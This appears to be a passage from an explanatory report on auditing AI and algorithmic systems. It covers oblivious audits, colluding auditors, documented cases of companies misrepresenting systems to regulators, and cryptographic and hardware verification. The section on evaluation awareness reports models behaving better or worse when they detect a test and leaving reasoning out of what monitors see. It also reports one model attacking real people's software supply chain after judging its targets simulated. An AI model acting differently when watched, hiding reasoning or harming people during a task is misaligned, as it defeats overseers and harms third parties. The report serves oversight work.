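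Garcia Bourrée and colleagues ran experiments on US census data about employment and on photographs of celebrities. Without a detection threshold, the manipulations they tested could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. They then set a threshold based on the accuracy of the best models they could train, and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases. The unfairness a company could hide fell to zero when the task was to tell whether a person was smiling. On the other tasks, a company could still hide some unfairness at every audit size they tried.

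Recognizing a smile is easy, so honest models make few errors and the regulator can set a strict error limit. Even honest models predict loan repayment much less accurately, so the lender's regulator would have to tolerate many errors. This gives a dishonest lender more room to change its answers.

### Hiding which answers the regulator will read

Few changes are enough in an ordinary audit partly because the company knows which answers count. A 2025 Reuters report that Godinot and colleagues cite describes Meta watching which searches Japanese regulators ran in its advertising library and removing the advertisements they would find. The oblivious audit of Godinot and colleagues prevents this by hiding the audit set from the company. For the lender, it would work as follows:

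1. The regulator and the lender agree on a long list of applications, the candidate set.
2. The lender decides every application on the list and stores the decisions in a table. It sends the regulator a cryptographic digest, a short code that commits it to this table without revealing what the table contains.
3. The regulator secretly draws a random audit set from the list and adds a few canaries.
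4. The regulator sends an encrypted request for each decision it wants. The lender's computer processes the request without decrypting it and returns an encrypted answer.
5. The regulator decrypts the answers, uses the digest to check that they came from the original table, and calculates the approval gap.

The fourth step uses private information retrieval. In the simplest version, the regulator sends a list of encrypted numbers, one for each position in the table. The number is 1 for the position the regulator wants and 0 for all the others. The encryption method allows a computer to multiply and add the numbers without decrypting them. The lender's computer multiplies each decision by the number for its position and adds up the results. Every other decision contributes zero, so the sum is an encrypted copy of the requested one. The lender doesn't learn which decision the regulator asked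 for, and the regulator learns nothing about the rest of the table.

The method is fast because the lender's model runs normally and only the table lookup is encrypted. In tests, retrieving one answer took about 0.1 seconds from a one-gigabyte table and 3.6 seconds from an eight-gigabyte one.

The lender can still falsify the table before it sends the digest. But since it doesn't know which entries the regulator will read, it has to make the whole candidate set look fair, with some margin in case the random sample has a larger gap than the full set. Let *N*ₘᵢₙ be the size of the smaller group in the candidate set. Here *d* is the true gap in that set, while *n*ₘᵢₙ still refers to the audit set. The main theorem of Godinot and colleagues is that a company can pass with probability at least 1 − *δ* by changing

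> (|*d*| − *ε* + √(2 ln(4/*δ*)/*n*ₘᵢₙ)) · *N*ₘᵢₙ

answers, rounded up. (This *δ* is the accepted risk of failing, not a distance.) The square root is the safety margin. Godinot and colleagues present the result as a measure of how much a deceptive company must falsify, but the proof shows only that this many changes are enough. It doesn't show that fewer would fail.

A longer candidate list does not by itself make manipulation easier to detect. Suppose the true gap is one point over the limit and the list has 1,000 applications from each group. The lender can bring the gap down to the limit by changing 10 of the 2,000 answers, or 0.5%. That is the same share as 2 in 400, so canaries are no more likely to catch it. But the lender would then fail about half the time, because a random sample is about as likely to show a gap above the limit as below it. To fail less often, the lender has to falsify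 a larger share of the answers.

The theorem's margin is often too large to use. With 200 audited applicants from each group and a 95% chance of passing, the margin is about 21 percentage points. If the limit is five points, the lender can't get the gap 21 points below it, because the gap can't be less than zero. The margin drops to five points only with about 3,500 audited applicants per group.

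Godinot and colleagues calculated detection rates for data on credit-card customers, criminal defendants and social media posts. In each case, the company wanted to hide half of its true gap and pass 80% of the time, and it failed to recognize a canary with probability 0.8. With 50 canaries, the results included:

| Data and groups compared | Changed answers, ordinary audit | Changed answers, oblivious audit | Detected, ordinary audit | Detected, oblivious audit |
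|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit-card customers, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Social media posts, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection was often about twice as likely in the oblivious audit, largely because of how the comparison was designed. In all seven settings tested, the margin was larger than the allowed gap, so the researchers assumed that the company would remove the whole gap from the candidate set, while in the ordinary audit it removed only half. This doubles the share of falsified answers. A company willing to accept a higher risk of failing could falsify fewer.

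Small groups are another weakness. Only 8% of the social media posts came from the smaller group, so the company needed to change very few answers, and even an audit with 50 canaries rarely detected the changes. Godinot and colleagues recommend large candidate sets with enough members of each group. They also acknowledge that a company could behave well on the candidate set and badly elsewhere. The digest proves that the lender didn't alter the table during the audit, but not that the deployed system produced it.

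### Auditors who work for the company

One auditor may not have enough realistic cases, particularly if they contain medical records or other private data. Several auditors, such as hospitals or employers, could each question the system and share only their totals. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if some auditors secretly help the company.

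Each auditor reports how many questions it asked about each group and how many received a positive decision. The combined totals give the same gap between groups that one auditor with all the questions would have measured. But nobody can check another auditor's totals, because the questions stay private.

In one experiment, 20 honest auditors tested a language model that labelled online comments as toxic or not. The model's rates for comments about Christians and Muslims differed by about 23 percentage points. Two dishonest auditors were enough to move the combined result into the range that counted as fair. Ignoring unusual reports doesn't solve this, because honest auditors also get very different results when they serve different populations. When the researchers made the auditors' data very uneven, the middle 90% of their individual estimates spanned 1.81 out of a possible 2.

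Biswas and colleagues propose a system called Auditopus, in which auditors report in rounds and ask a fixed number of questions each time. Each auditor compares every other auditor's new report with that auditor's own earlier reports. The comparison covers the mix of groups and the rate of positive decisions in each, and produces a suspicion score *S*, the largest deviation measured in standard deviations. The new report then gets a weight of

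> 1/(1 + *S*)².

A report one standard deviation from the auditor's past results gets a quarter of the normal weight, and a report four standard deviations away gets a twenty-fifth. An honest auditor draws its questions from the same collection every time, so its results should stay fairly stable. The dishonest auditors in the experiments kept changing their numbers to cancel out what the honest ones had reported.

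On two datasets and with two language models, Auditopus reduced the average error by up to 78% compared with no defence, and by at least 62% compared with standard methods for limiting the influence of outliers. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no moderately or very unfair model passed as fair. Models close to the limit were harder to judge, because a small error can reverse the verdict.

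The suspicion score measures only how consistent an auditor is, so false reports that stay the same from round to round would not look suspicious. Biswas and colleagues also assume that dishonest auditors don't coordinate and that nobody can join under several names. Most importantly, they assume that the company can't tell auditors from ordinary users and so answers both in the same way. If the company could recognize the honest auditors, it could give them false answers and would not need dishonest ones.

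## Has access provided by companies misrepresented their systems?

Yes, regulators and researchers have several times received answers or data that did not match what the public encountered. Volkswagen admitted causing the mismatch deliberately. In other cases, the company made an error, changed its system during a study, or denies the accusation. Each time, evidence other than the original test or data revealed the difference.

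| Case | What outsiders relied on | What exposed the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's diesel cars | Laboratory tests | Measurements on the road |
| Meta's removal of scam advertisements | Searches of a public database | Internal company documents |
| Facebook's data for researchers | A dataset that Facebook supplied | Another report that Facebook had published |
| Facebook's 2020 election study | An experiment on the news feed | Data on which links users saw over a longer period |
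| TikTok's research interface | Data on videos that TikTok supplied | Records that users donated |
| Services running open language models | Paid interfaces | The models' published weights |
| OpenAI's coding agents | A safety test | Logs of real use |

### Volkswagen

US regulators tested the exhaust of new cars in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's diesels passed these tests. Then the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on ordinary roads. In 2014 the engineers reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

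Volkswagen blamed its cars' high emissions on technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars and found that their emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the real cause only in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models without an explanation. The cars' software used signals such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position to recognize laboratory tests. It ran the emission controls fully during tests and weakened them on the road. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

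The inspectors had direct access to the same cars that customers drove, but they made the mistake of testing them in a way the software could detect. A program can distinguish a test from real use only if its inputs differ, so Volkswagen's software needed some sign that it was being tested, such as a steering wheel that never turned. The road measurements revealed a discrepancy but not its cause, and more than a year passed before Volkswagen's admission.

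### Meta's Ad Library

In 2024, Japanese regulators searched Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, to judge how well Meta dealt with scams. According to internal documents reviewed by Reuters (republished in Carrier Management, 2025), Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users most often entered to find scam advertisements. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the results that looked fraudulent. By the end, they had gone four days without finding any. A Japanese legislator told the press that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared.

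Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading, because Meta had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. He also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

Stone is right that the deleted advertisements were gone, so no search result was false, but the searches were no longer a fair sample of the advertisements that remained. Suppose a country has 100,000 scam advertisements and the popular searches find 1,000 of them. Deleting those 1,000 cuts the number that regulators see to zero but the total by only 1%.

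The documents are strong evidence that Meta wanted this effect. They describe the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Meta later compiled keyword lists for other countries, which one document describes as "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". It also changed the library so that each new search triggered another check of the advertisements it returned.

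Meta had much better information than the regulators could get by searching. One internal analysis estimated that, before Taiwan required identity checks, about 18% of Meta's advertising there broke at least one rule against false advertising or banned products.

Godinot and colleagues, who designed the oblivious audit, write that Meta monitored the keywords Japanese regulators used. Reuters' account is slightly different, describing a list of the most popular searches among all Japanese users of the library. The difference affects the remedy, because keeping the actual searches secret gives little protection if a company can guess what a regulator will look for. The regulator also has to choose searches that are hard to predict.

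### Faulty data, a changed feed and missing videos

Facebook gave researchers a large dataset on how people interacted with links and posts, and many used it to study misinformation. In September 2021 The New York Times and The Washington Post reported that the dataset left out about half of Facebook's US users. The missing users' political leanings were not clear from their activity, so the data overrepresented people who engaged with politics. Facebook called this a technical error, apologized and promised to correct the data.

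Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had discovered the problem by comparing the dataset with a report on popular posts that Facebook had just published. Facebook produced both, and the comparison worked because nobody there had made them agree. A company that wanted to deceive researchers could have made the two consistent before publishing them.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Facebook gave some users a chronological feed and left others with the usual feed, which an algorithm ranks. In 2023 they reported that the chronological feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources. But Facebook had introduced emergency measures against election misinformation partway through the experiment, so the ranked feed contained less of this material than usual. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues showed this in 2024 with data on which news links users had seen before, during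 and after the emergency period.

Godinot and colleagues cite this as a case in which the algorithm changed without notice, but Facebook had spoken publicly about temporary election measures. The 2023 article did not take those measures into account. Its results may be correct for the feed people had during those months, but they are weak evidence about the feed Facebook normally ran.

TikTok offers researchers an interface to data about its videos. In 2025, Carlos Entrena-Serrano and colleagues at the non-profit AI Forensics compared this data with records that TikTok users had donated. The interface had no data for about one in eight of the videos these users had seen. The missing videos included advertisements and some of TikTok's own posts, and the team could find no reason for the gaps.

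A gap of that size can change a verdict. Suppose 4% of the videos that the interface does cover break some rule. The true share could then be anywhere from 7/8 × 4% = 3.5%, if none of the missing videos break it, to 3.5% + 12.5% = 16%, if all of them do. Without the donated records, a researcher would not know this uncertainty existed. Godinot considers asking users for their data the easiest way to audit a system in principle, but notes that concerns about privacy and computing lead auditors to query or scrape the system instead.

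### Does an interface serve the model it names?

Many companies sell access to open language models, whose weights anyone can download. A company can save money by serving a compressed version or a different model under the same name. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested for this in 2024. They ran the published weights themselves, collected answers to the same prompts from the commercial service, and used a statistical test to check whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

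In a first trial on deliberately altered models, the test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time, using about ten answers per prompt. It was then applied to 31 commercial interfaces that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. A test with the usual 5% rate of false alarms would flag only one or two of 31 faithful interfaces, so chance probably doesn't explain most of the eleven.

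Compression, a software error or an undisclosed setting can make a served model's answers differ from the published model's, so a difference doesn't prove that the company swapped the model to deceive its customers. The cause may not matter much to a regulator, since in any of these cases a verdict on the published model might not apply to the served one.

A company that wants to avoid detection can make the test much weaker. In 2025 Will Cai and colleagues found that methods that examine only a model's text output had trouble detecting compressed models and companies that substituted another model for only some requests. If a company swaps the model for a tenth of requests, the difference between the two sets of answers is a tenth of what it would be if the company swapped it for all of them. The tester then needs roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect the swap, because the number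 required grows with the inverse square of the difference.

Sometimes a company discloses that it has substituted a different version of its model, but few people notice. In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had come second on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Meta mentioned in the announcement that the version on the website was an experimental one tuned for conversation. People could download only a different version, and users noticed that the two wrote very differently. When LMArena tested the public version, it ranked around 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

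All these comparisons relied on published weights. For closed models such as Claude and the GPT series, outsiders have no reference copy. They can compare two of a company's interfaces with each other, as Wang and colleagues did with chat pages and APIs, but a difference would not show which interface, if either, runs the model the company names.

### Models that notice the test

A language model can behave differently in a test even if the company has not swapped the model or altered its answers. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognize a test. As in the Volkswagen case, the same system reacts to clues in its inputs that it is being tested, but nobody has to program the reaction.

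The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before their release. In December 2026 it warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). The technical report behind the findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

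The 96% counts runs in which the model considered the possibility that it was in a test. It doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was, or how often this changed what it did. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) analyses separately whether models tend to distinguish tests from real use and whether they can. A model that rarely mentions tests may still be good at recognizing them.

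A model may also not write down everything it has noticed. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing any working, including some that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when testers told them to. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

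Anthropic has instead tried to detect evaluation awareness by reading the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading this activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

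### What awareness does to behaviour

Models may behave well only when they think someone is testing them, and one small experiment is consistent with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

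peralice calls the result very tentative, since the work took only a couple of days and measured only the change that had looked most telling in earlier work. The experiment also shows what happens when a prompt announces a test, which may differ from what happens when a model works it out.

A larger study at OpenAI found the opposite pattern. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real situations taken from anonymized logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

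The explanation may be how the models interpreted the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction may ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen caution that their test cases matched real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

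OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore still useful for ranking models, but it would be much less useful to a regulator deciding whether one model meets a fixed standard. If the rule required a model to respect at least 80% of warnings, a score of 60% would not show that the model breaks it. With the same gaps between test and real use, the real rate might be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Another test could overstate the real rate instead.

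Models can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI evaluation of hacking skills in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model appears to think that nothing is real.

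These results show that awareness can change a model's behaviour, but they don't predict the direction of the change for a new model or test. Measuring the direction requires records of real use, and OpenAI could make its comparison because it holds those logs. A regulator with only a test account can vary its prompts, as peralice did, but it can't see how the model behaves with the public.

The other approach is to make tests impossible to recognize. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue them. When the task involves tools, a second language model imitates the tools' responses. OpenAI reports that inconsistencies in these responses can still reveal that the situation is artificial, and that newer models may easily spot tests that seemed realistic to older ones.

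### Why the cases give no base rate

All these cases came to light, so we can't use them to estimate how common the problem is. The five known cases might be five of ten or five of five hundred, and we can't determine which from the cases alone. They also come from places where a second source of evidence happened to exist. Outsiders can measure a car's exhaust on the road, but they rarely see a company's internal memos.

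The study of open language models comes closest to measuring how often companies' interfaces misrepresent their systems, because the researchers chose 31 interfaces without knowing which would fail the test. Eleven failed, but the study covered only four models from one developer in the summer of 2024. Some failures may reflect harmless differences, and the test misses some alterations. Nobody outside the companies can repeat the study for closed models.

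## Can a company prove which system gave the answers?

A company can prove, without revealing the weights, that a particular system, fixed in advance, produced a particular answer. As Godinot and colleagues note, cryptographic methods typically need the company's active cooperation, so a regulator would have to require their use.

### Committing to a system

A cryptographic commitment lets a lender fix its weights in advance without revealing them. The lender feeds the weights and a random number into a public function and publishes the short code it produces. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the two properties this function needs. It must be *hiding*, so the code reveals nothing about the weights, and *binding*, so the lender cannot feasibly find different weights that match the same code. If the lender later reveals the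 weights and the random number, anyone can recompute the code and compare it with the published one.

The lender has to commit to more than the weights. If it left out the cut-off score, for example, it could keep the same weights and lower the cut-off for one group. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) lists other parts of a language model that the commitment must cover, including the way it splits text into tokens and the rule for choosing the next one. The paper also points out that a commitment binds particular weights, not a product name.

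A commitment by itself proves only that the lender had chosen some system by a certain date, not that any applicant's form reached it.

### Re-running a sample of decisions

The simplest way to connect decisions to the committed system is to repeat some of them:

1. The lender commits to its system at the start of the year.
2. It logs every application and decision, with any random numbers the system used, and commits to the log.
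3. At the end of the year, the regulator draws a random sample from the log.
4. An inspector checks that the lender's weights match the commitment, runs the system on the sampled applications and compares the results with the log.

As with the clean random tests, 300 matching re-runs show with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the logged decisions differ from what the committed system would have decided.

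This assumes that an honest re-run gives the same result, but with language models it often doesn't. *LLM-42* (2026) traces the problem to rounding errors, which vary with the order of additions. That order can depend on which other requests the computer is handling, and a tiny difference may change a word. According to *EigenAI* (2026), if the check is whether two outputs are equal, even a one-bit difference makes it impossible to tell an honest mismatch from cheating.

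Engineers have tried two solutions. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and Zhang, 2026) presents software for running language models and proves that, with a fixed model and configuration, the software's numerical outputs are identical to the last bit however the computer groups its requests. In *DiFR* (2025), the checker repeats the calculation with the same random numbers, tolerates small numerical differences and looks for larger ones. The paper's tests did not cover speculative decoding, a common way to save time in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

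To re-run the logged entries, the regulator or someone it trusts must have the model's weights. Re-running also checks only what is in the log. If the lender leaves out a thousand refused applicants, every sampled entry can still match its re-run.

### How a weak computer can check a strong one

A regulator can check a long calculation without repeating it. Most of a neural network's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the lender reports that *Y* = *WX*, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Recomputing the product in the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications. In a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, the regulator instead picks a random list of numbers *r* and checks whether

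> *Yr* = *W*(*Xr*).

This takes about 300 million multiplications. If the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime *p* and *Y* is wrong anywhere, the two sides agree with probability at most 1/*p*.

Interactive proofs extend this idea to whole calculations. A powerful prover, here the lender, makes a claim, and a weak verifier, here the regulator, replies with random questions that a false claim is very unlikely to survive. Many modern systems use a protocol called sumcheck, which proves the total of a formula over all combinations of zeros and ones. Take the formula *g*(*a*, *b*) = 3*a* + 2*ab* + 1. Its four values are 1, 1, 4 and 6, so the lender claims a total of 12. They proceed as follows:

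1. The lender adds up over *b* only and sends the result, 8*a* + 2. The regulator puts in *a* = 0 and *a* = 1, gets 2 and 10, and confirms that they add up to 12.
2. The regulator picks a random value, say *a* = 7. The lender's expression gives 58, so *g*(7, 0) + *g*(7, 1) should be 58.
3. The lender sends *g*(7, *b*) = 22 + 14*b*. The regulator gets 22 and 36, which do add up to 58.
4. The regulator picks *b* = 5. The lender's expression gives 92, and the regulator works out *g*(7, 5) itself and also gets 92.

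If the lender had claimed 13, it would have had to send a false expression in the first step. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false expression would almost certainly differ from the true one at a random *a*, and the lender would have to lie again in the next step. The regulator would catch the lie at the end by calculating *g* at one point. With forty variables, the total has about a trillion terms, but the protocol has only forty rounds.

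The Fiat–Shamir method removes the need for a conversation by replacing each of the regulator's random choices with a hash, a short code calculated from everything the lender has sent so far. The lender can then write the whole proof alone, and any number of regulators can check it later.

### Zero-knowledge proofs for language models

Freivalds's check requires the regulator to have the weights *W*, but a zero-knowledge proof does not. The lender proves a statement such as "I know weights that match the published commitment, and for this application they give a refusal", and the regulator learns only that the statement is true. The proof must be *complete*, meaning an honest lender can always convince the regulator, and *sound*, meaning a dishonest one almost never can.

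Proving a calculation takes far longer than doing it. In *Jolt Atlas* (2026), a laptop took 14 seconds to prove one run of a toy language model with 250,000 weights. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports ten minutes for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million weights; an earlier tool took an hour on the same hardware. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving a run of GPT-2 Large, the largest version tested, took about nine minutes for a text of only 16 tokens.

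Specialized systems handle bigger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured one called zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion weights. Proving a run took 388 seconds and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. At that speed, a lender would need about 120 machines running all year to prove one run for each of ten million applications. The paper's own protocol takes milliseconds, but its security rests on an assumption supported by experiments rather than on cryptography.

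*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls zero-knowledge proofs prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights, but *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a provable version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. The system cuts each matrix into small pieces, proves each piece separately and merges the results into a single proof. The size of that proof doesn't depend on the size of the model.

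Lim and Yong reduced the work of proving a Llama-2-70B run by proving only part of the calculation. They divided the run into 163 chunks and committed to all the numbers that pass from one chunk to the next. After they had committed, a random draw selected three chunks, which they proved along with the two that connect to the prompt and the answer. Proving took 21 minutes and verification took 46 seconds, but the run itself took roughly 13 hours because the model had to use slow whole-number arithmetic. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they may leak information about the weights.

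Sampling greatly weakens the guarantee. If exactly one of the 161 other chunks is false, a regulator who checks three at random has a 3/161, or 1.9%, chance of finding it. The regulator would need 160 independent audits of the same fault for a 95% chance of catching it.

The regulator also has to control the random draw that selects which chunks to prove. If a hash of the lender's own commitments decides the selection, the lender can fabricate a chunk, see whether it is selected, and if so change the commitment and try again. On GPT-2, each attempt took Lim and Yong 12.5 milliseconds. Fiat–Shamir is normally safe against such retries because each false proof has a negligible chance of passing, but here a false chunk goes unchecked 98% of the time. The random number therefore has to come from outside the lender, after the lender has committed.

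A sound proof can still be about the wrong model. These proof systems use whole numbers, while companies usually run models with rounded decimals. Lim and Yong compared the two versions of a model with 1.1 billion weights and found that the versions chose the same next token about 85% of the time. If the lender serves the decimal version but proves the whole-number one, its proofs cover only an approximation of the model it serves, and the regulator again needs to know how far the two can differ.

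### Proving a fairness bound

A company can also prove a fact about its system as a whole. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol for this called ZKAudit. The company publishes commitments to its training data and its final weights, with a proof that training on those data produced those weights. An auditor then chooses a calculation. The company runs it on the hidden data and weights, and publishes the result with a proof that it is correct.

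Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the cost of ZKAudit's audits from cloud computing prices. Estimating where a recommender system ranks an item, to see whether the company is suppressing it, cost $0.42 for accuracy within five percentage points and $10.59 for accuracy within one. Checking about a thousand training images for copyright or demographic balance cost $108. The most expensive audit, which repeated the training to see how a change would affect the recommendations, cost $8,456. The audited models were small image classifiers and recommender systems, although *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents proofs of training for large language models. ZKAudit reveals the model's design and doesn't protect against manipulated training data.

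A correct proof can still mislead if the company has manipulated the training data. Luck and colleagues showed that a company that knows the audit questions before committing to a model can build its training data so that an honestly trained model does well on those questions and badly on others. One of their models scored over 99% on the audit set and under 30% on new cases from the same distribution. In the lender's case, every proof could be valid, and customers could verify that the audited model decides their applications, even though the approval gap is small only for the applicants in the audit set. The regulator can prevent this by drawing its test cases after the lender commits to a model, independently of the model and its training data.

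Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, avoid a separate test set by auditing the decisions that real customers receive. For the lender, their method works like this:

1. The lender commits to its model and proves, in zero knowledge, that the approval gap on some set of past applications is within the limit.
2. When an applicant gets a decision, the applicant's software sends the regulator a hash of the application, the decision and the random numbers used. The hash doesn't reveal any of these.
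3. At the audit, the lender commits to its records of all these decisions and proves that the approval gap across them is within the limit.
4. The regulator draws *ν* records at random from each group. For each one, the lender proves that the committed model made that decision and that the record matches the applicant's hash.

The last step deters the lender from altering its records or using another model. If cheating changes the measured gap by *ε*, the regulator catches it with probability at least

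> 1 − (1 − *ε*/2)^*ν*.

With 3,800 records from each group, a lender that hides one percentage point has about a five in a billion chance of escaping detection. If it hides a quarter of a point, the chance is 0.9%. The required sample doesn't grow with the number of customers.

The method adds little delay for customers, because the slow proofs come later. In tests with a simple statistical model, answering a customer took about a quarter of a second, and the audit took about 83 minutes on a laptop. For a neural network with 42.5 million weights, Franzese and colleagues estimate an average of 9.7 seconds per customer query.

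The audit depends on the lender, the applicants and the regulator not colluding, and on the lender being unable to create fake applicants. Otherwise, the lender could invent a thousand people from the disadvantaged group and approve them, which would shrink the measured gap. The audit also misses applicants whose software never sends a hash.

The certificate may also cover a different rule from the one in the law. The method in *OATH* can set a separate cut-off score for each group to bring the approval gap within the limit. Like separate income thresholds, separate cut-offs can satisfy the lender's rate rule while breaking its comparison rule.

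### Secure hardware and KNOX

Attestation replaces most of the mathematics with trust in a chip. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, with its memory encrypted so that even the computer's operator can't read or change it. The lender would use one as follows:

1. It loads its model and the surrounding software into the protected area.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded, and that software does the same for the weights.
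3. The chip signs these hashes with a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
4. The regulator checks the signature, then compares the hashes with those of the system it has audited.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to safety tests. The audit runs inside the protected hardware, the results go into a public registry, and users can check that they are talking to the model that passed. The researchers built a prototype with Llama-3.1.

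*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses secure hardware for a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which a regulator observes an AI system before its release. It is designed for agents that use tools. Suppose the lender's agent has to summarize an applicant's bank statements and email the result to a loan officer. One language model, the planner, lists the expected tool calls, and KNOX adds the applicable privacy laws, the permitted system operations and the conditions for stopping. Another model, the executor, carries out the task, and a monitor blocks any action that doesn't match the plan.

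KNOX records every action and verdict in a log. Each entry *i* has a hash

> *cᵢ* = H(*cᵢ*₋₁ ‖ *i* ‖ *mᵢ*),

where *mᵢ* is a hash of the entry's content and ‖ means joining the pieces together. Since each hash depends on the one before it, deleting, changing or reordering an entry changes the last one. The hardware certifies the final result, so several regulators can check the whole log without trusting the lender or each other.

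Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 chip, using executors with 8 to 14 billion weights and simulated tools. KNOX added less than 1% to the running time. They cite earlier measurements in which the overhead of using the protected hardware was under 7%. This is much less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof requires.

The monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan. KNOX's check for compliance with privacy law was less reliable, because it uses a language model as the judge. The judge stopped every prohibited disclosure with two of the executors, but only 81.8% with the third. It also blocked between 4% and 10% of permitted disclosures. The hardware can certify that the judge approved an email, but not that the approval was correct.

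The hardware's signature also does not directly show that KNOX installed the filters that restrict the executor. These filters are separate from the monitor and prevent tools from using the operating system in ways the monitor cannot detect. In the tests, the monitor alone prevented 74% of unauthorized operations, and the filters stopped the rest.

Physical security may matter more to the lender's regulator. Duddu and colleagues exclude attacks by anyone with physical access to the machine, and cite recent attacks that steal secrets by placing a device between the processor and its memory. If the lender owns the machine, the regulator would have to either trust the company it is checking or require the machine to be in an independent data centre.

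### What each method leaves on trust

| Method | What it can establish | What the regulator still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The lender fixed a system by a certain date | That applicants reach this system |
| Re-running a sample | Logged decisions match the committed system, within a statistical error | The inspector, and the completeness of the log |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | The committed system gives this answer to this input | The proof system, and that the applicant received this answer |
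| Fairness proof with applicants' hashes | The gap among recorded applicants is within the limit, apart from a small error | That the applicants are real and send their hashes, and that this is the gap the law means |
| Secure hardware | A program with this hash ran and produced this record | The chip's manufacturer, the machine's physical security, and whoever audited the program |

Some proof systems require trust in people as well as mathematics, because they need a one-time setup and anyone who keeps a secret generated during it can forge proofs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues could use a setup that more than 75 parties had contributed to, which is safe if at least one of them was honest. Lim and Yong generated their own setup for testing and warn that it would not be secure in real use.

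None of these methods forces the lender to use the proven system for real applicants. The lender could run it only for the regulator's test account. Preventing this requires applicants to take part, either by sending hashes as in *OATH* or by using software that rejects any decision without a valid proof or attestation. Even then, the lender could decide some applications by telephone and leave no record.

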